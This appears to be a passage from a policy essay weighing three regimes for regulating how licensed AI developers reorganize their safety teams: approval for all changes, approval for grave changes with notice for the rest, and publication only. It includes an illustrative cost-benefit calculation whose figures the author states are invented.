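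Approval may also shift blame. If an embedded team later misses a dangerous capability, the developer can point out that the regulator approved the arrangement, and the regulator might hesitate to penalize a failure it helped make possible. Officials who foresee this could become too cautious, because the public will hear about a bad reorganization they approved but probably not about a good one they refused. The licence can specify that approval is no defence and that the developer must keep the function adequate at all times. This settles the legal position fairly well but does less to reduce the embarrassment of officials who have to investigate their own decision.

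A rough calculation shows how the harm avoided compares with these costs. If each grave application costs $2 million in staff time, delay and wrongly refused improvements, 20% of applications are harmful, and the regulator stops half of those, then one application in ten leads to a useful refusal, and each useful refusal costs $20 million. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, approval pays for itself when the average harmful change would have raised the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 5,000. If the worst plausible accident would cost $1 billion, the threshold is one in 50.

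All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure how much a reorganization increases risk. The calculation still helps show where people disagree. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously will find one in 5,000 a low threshold, while someone who thinks the danger is mostly hype will reject an approval requirement at any realistic cost. The threshold also depends on the regulator's competence. If the regulator stops only one harmful change in ten, the threshold for a $100 billion catastrophe rises to one in 1,000.

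### Three policies compared

The government could require approval for every change, require approval for only the most serious changes and notice of the rest, or require only that firms publish the changes they have made.

| Policy | What it does best | Main weakness | Assumptions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for all changes | Catches small cuts before they add up | Many delays and mistaken refusals | Small changes are often harmful, models change slowly, and the regulator has plenty of independent experts |
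| Approval for the gravest, notice of the rest | Concentrates scarce inspectors on losses that are hard to reverse | Firms can describe a grave change as a minor one | Grave changes are recognizable, some losses are permanent, and the regulator is competent but short of staff |
| Publication only | Leaves firms free to try different structures | The staff may have gone before anyone objects | Outsiders can respond before harm occurs, lost teams are replaceable, or the regulator is weak or partisan |

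Requiring approval for all changes is the hardest option to justify. Its one real advantage is that it stops firms from avoiding review by splitting a large reorganization into small steps, but a cumulative limit measured from the baseline would prevent most of that without making a firm apply to move two testers. Requiring approval for all changes would also discourage new teams the most, since a firm would need permission to make even a small correction to one.

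Publication looks better if a firm's peers, customers and auditors can put pressure on it quickly. According to SmarterX, Ball has proposed that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework. In *What Should Be Done*, he argues that only real-world experience can show what good technical safety looks like. That favours letting firms experiment with their organizations too, though they learn slowly from experience when the failures that matter are rare.

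The mixed policy depends heavily on the boundary between grave and minor changes. It would work well for a proposal to end biological testing or put it under the head of product, because the loss would be easy to describe and hard to reverse. It would work less well for a proposal to embed specialists in research groups. A regulator notified of that change could ask questions but should usually let the firm try it.

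The mixed policy is the best of the three under the assumptions that seem most plausible for a licensed developer. These are that some safety functions are hard to rebuild, that managers have reasons to neglect them, and that an inspector can recognize at least the worst cases. The policy also assumes that the regulator is independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If the White House could decide which safety teams a company may close, it would probably be safer to rely on publication and on auditors whom neither the company nor the president could dismiss, even though these checks would sometimes come too late.
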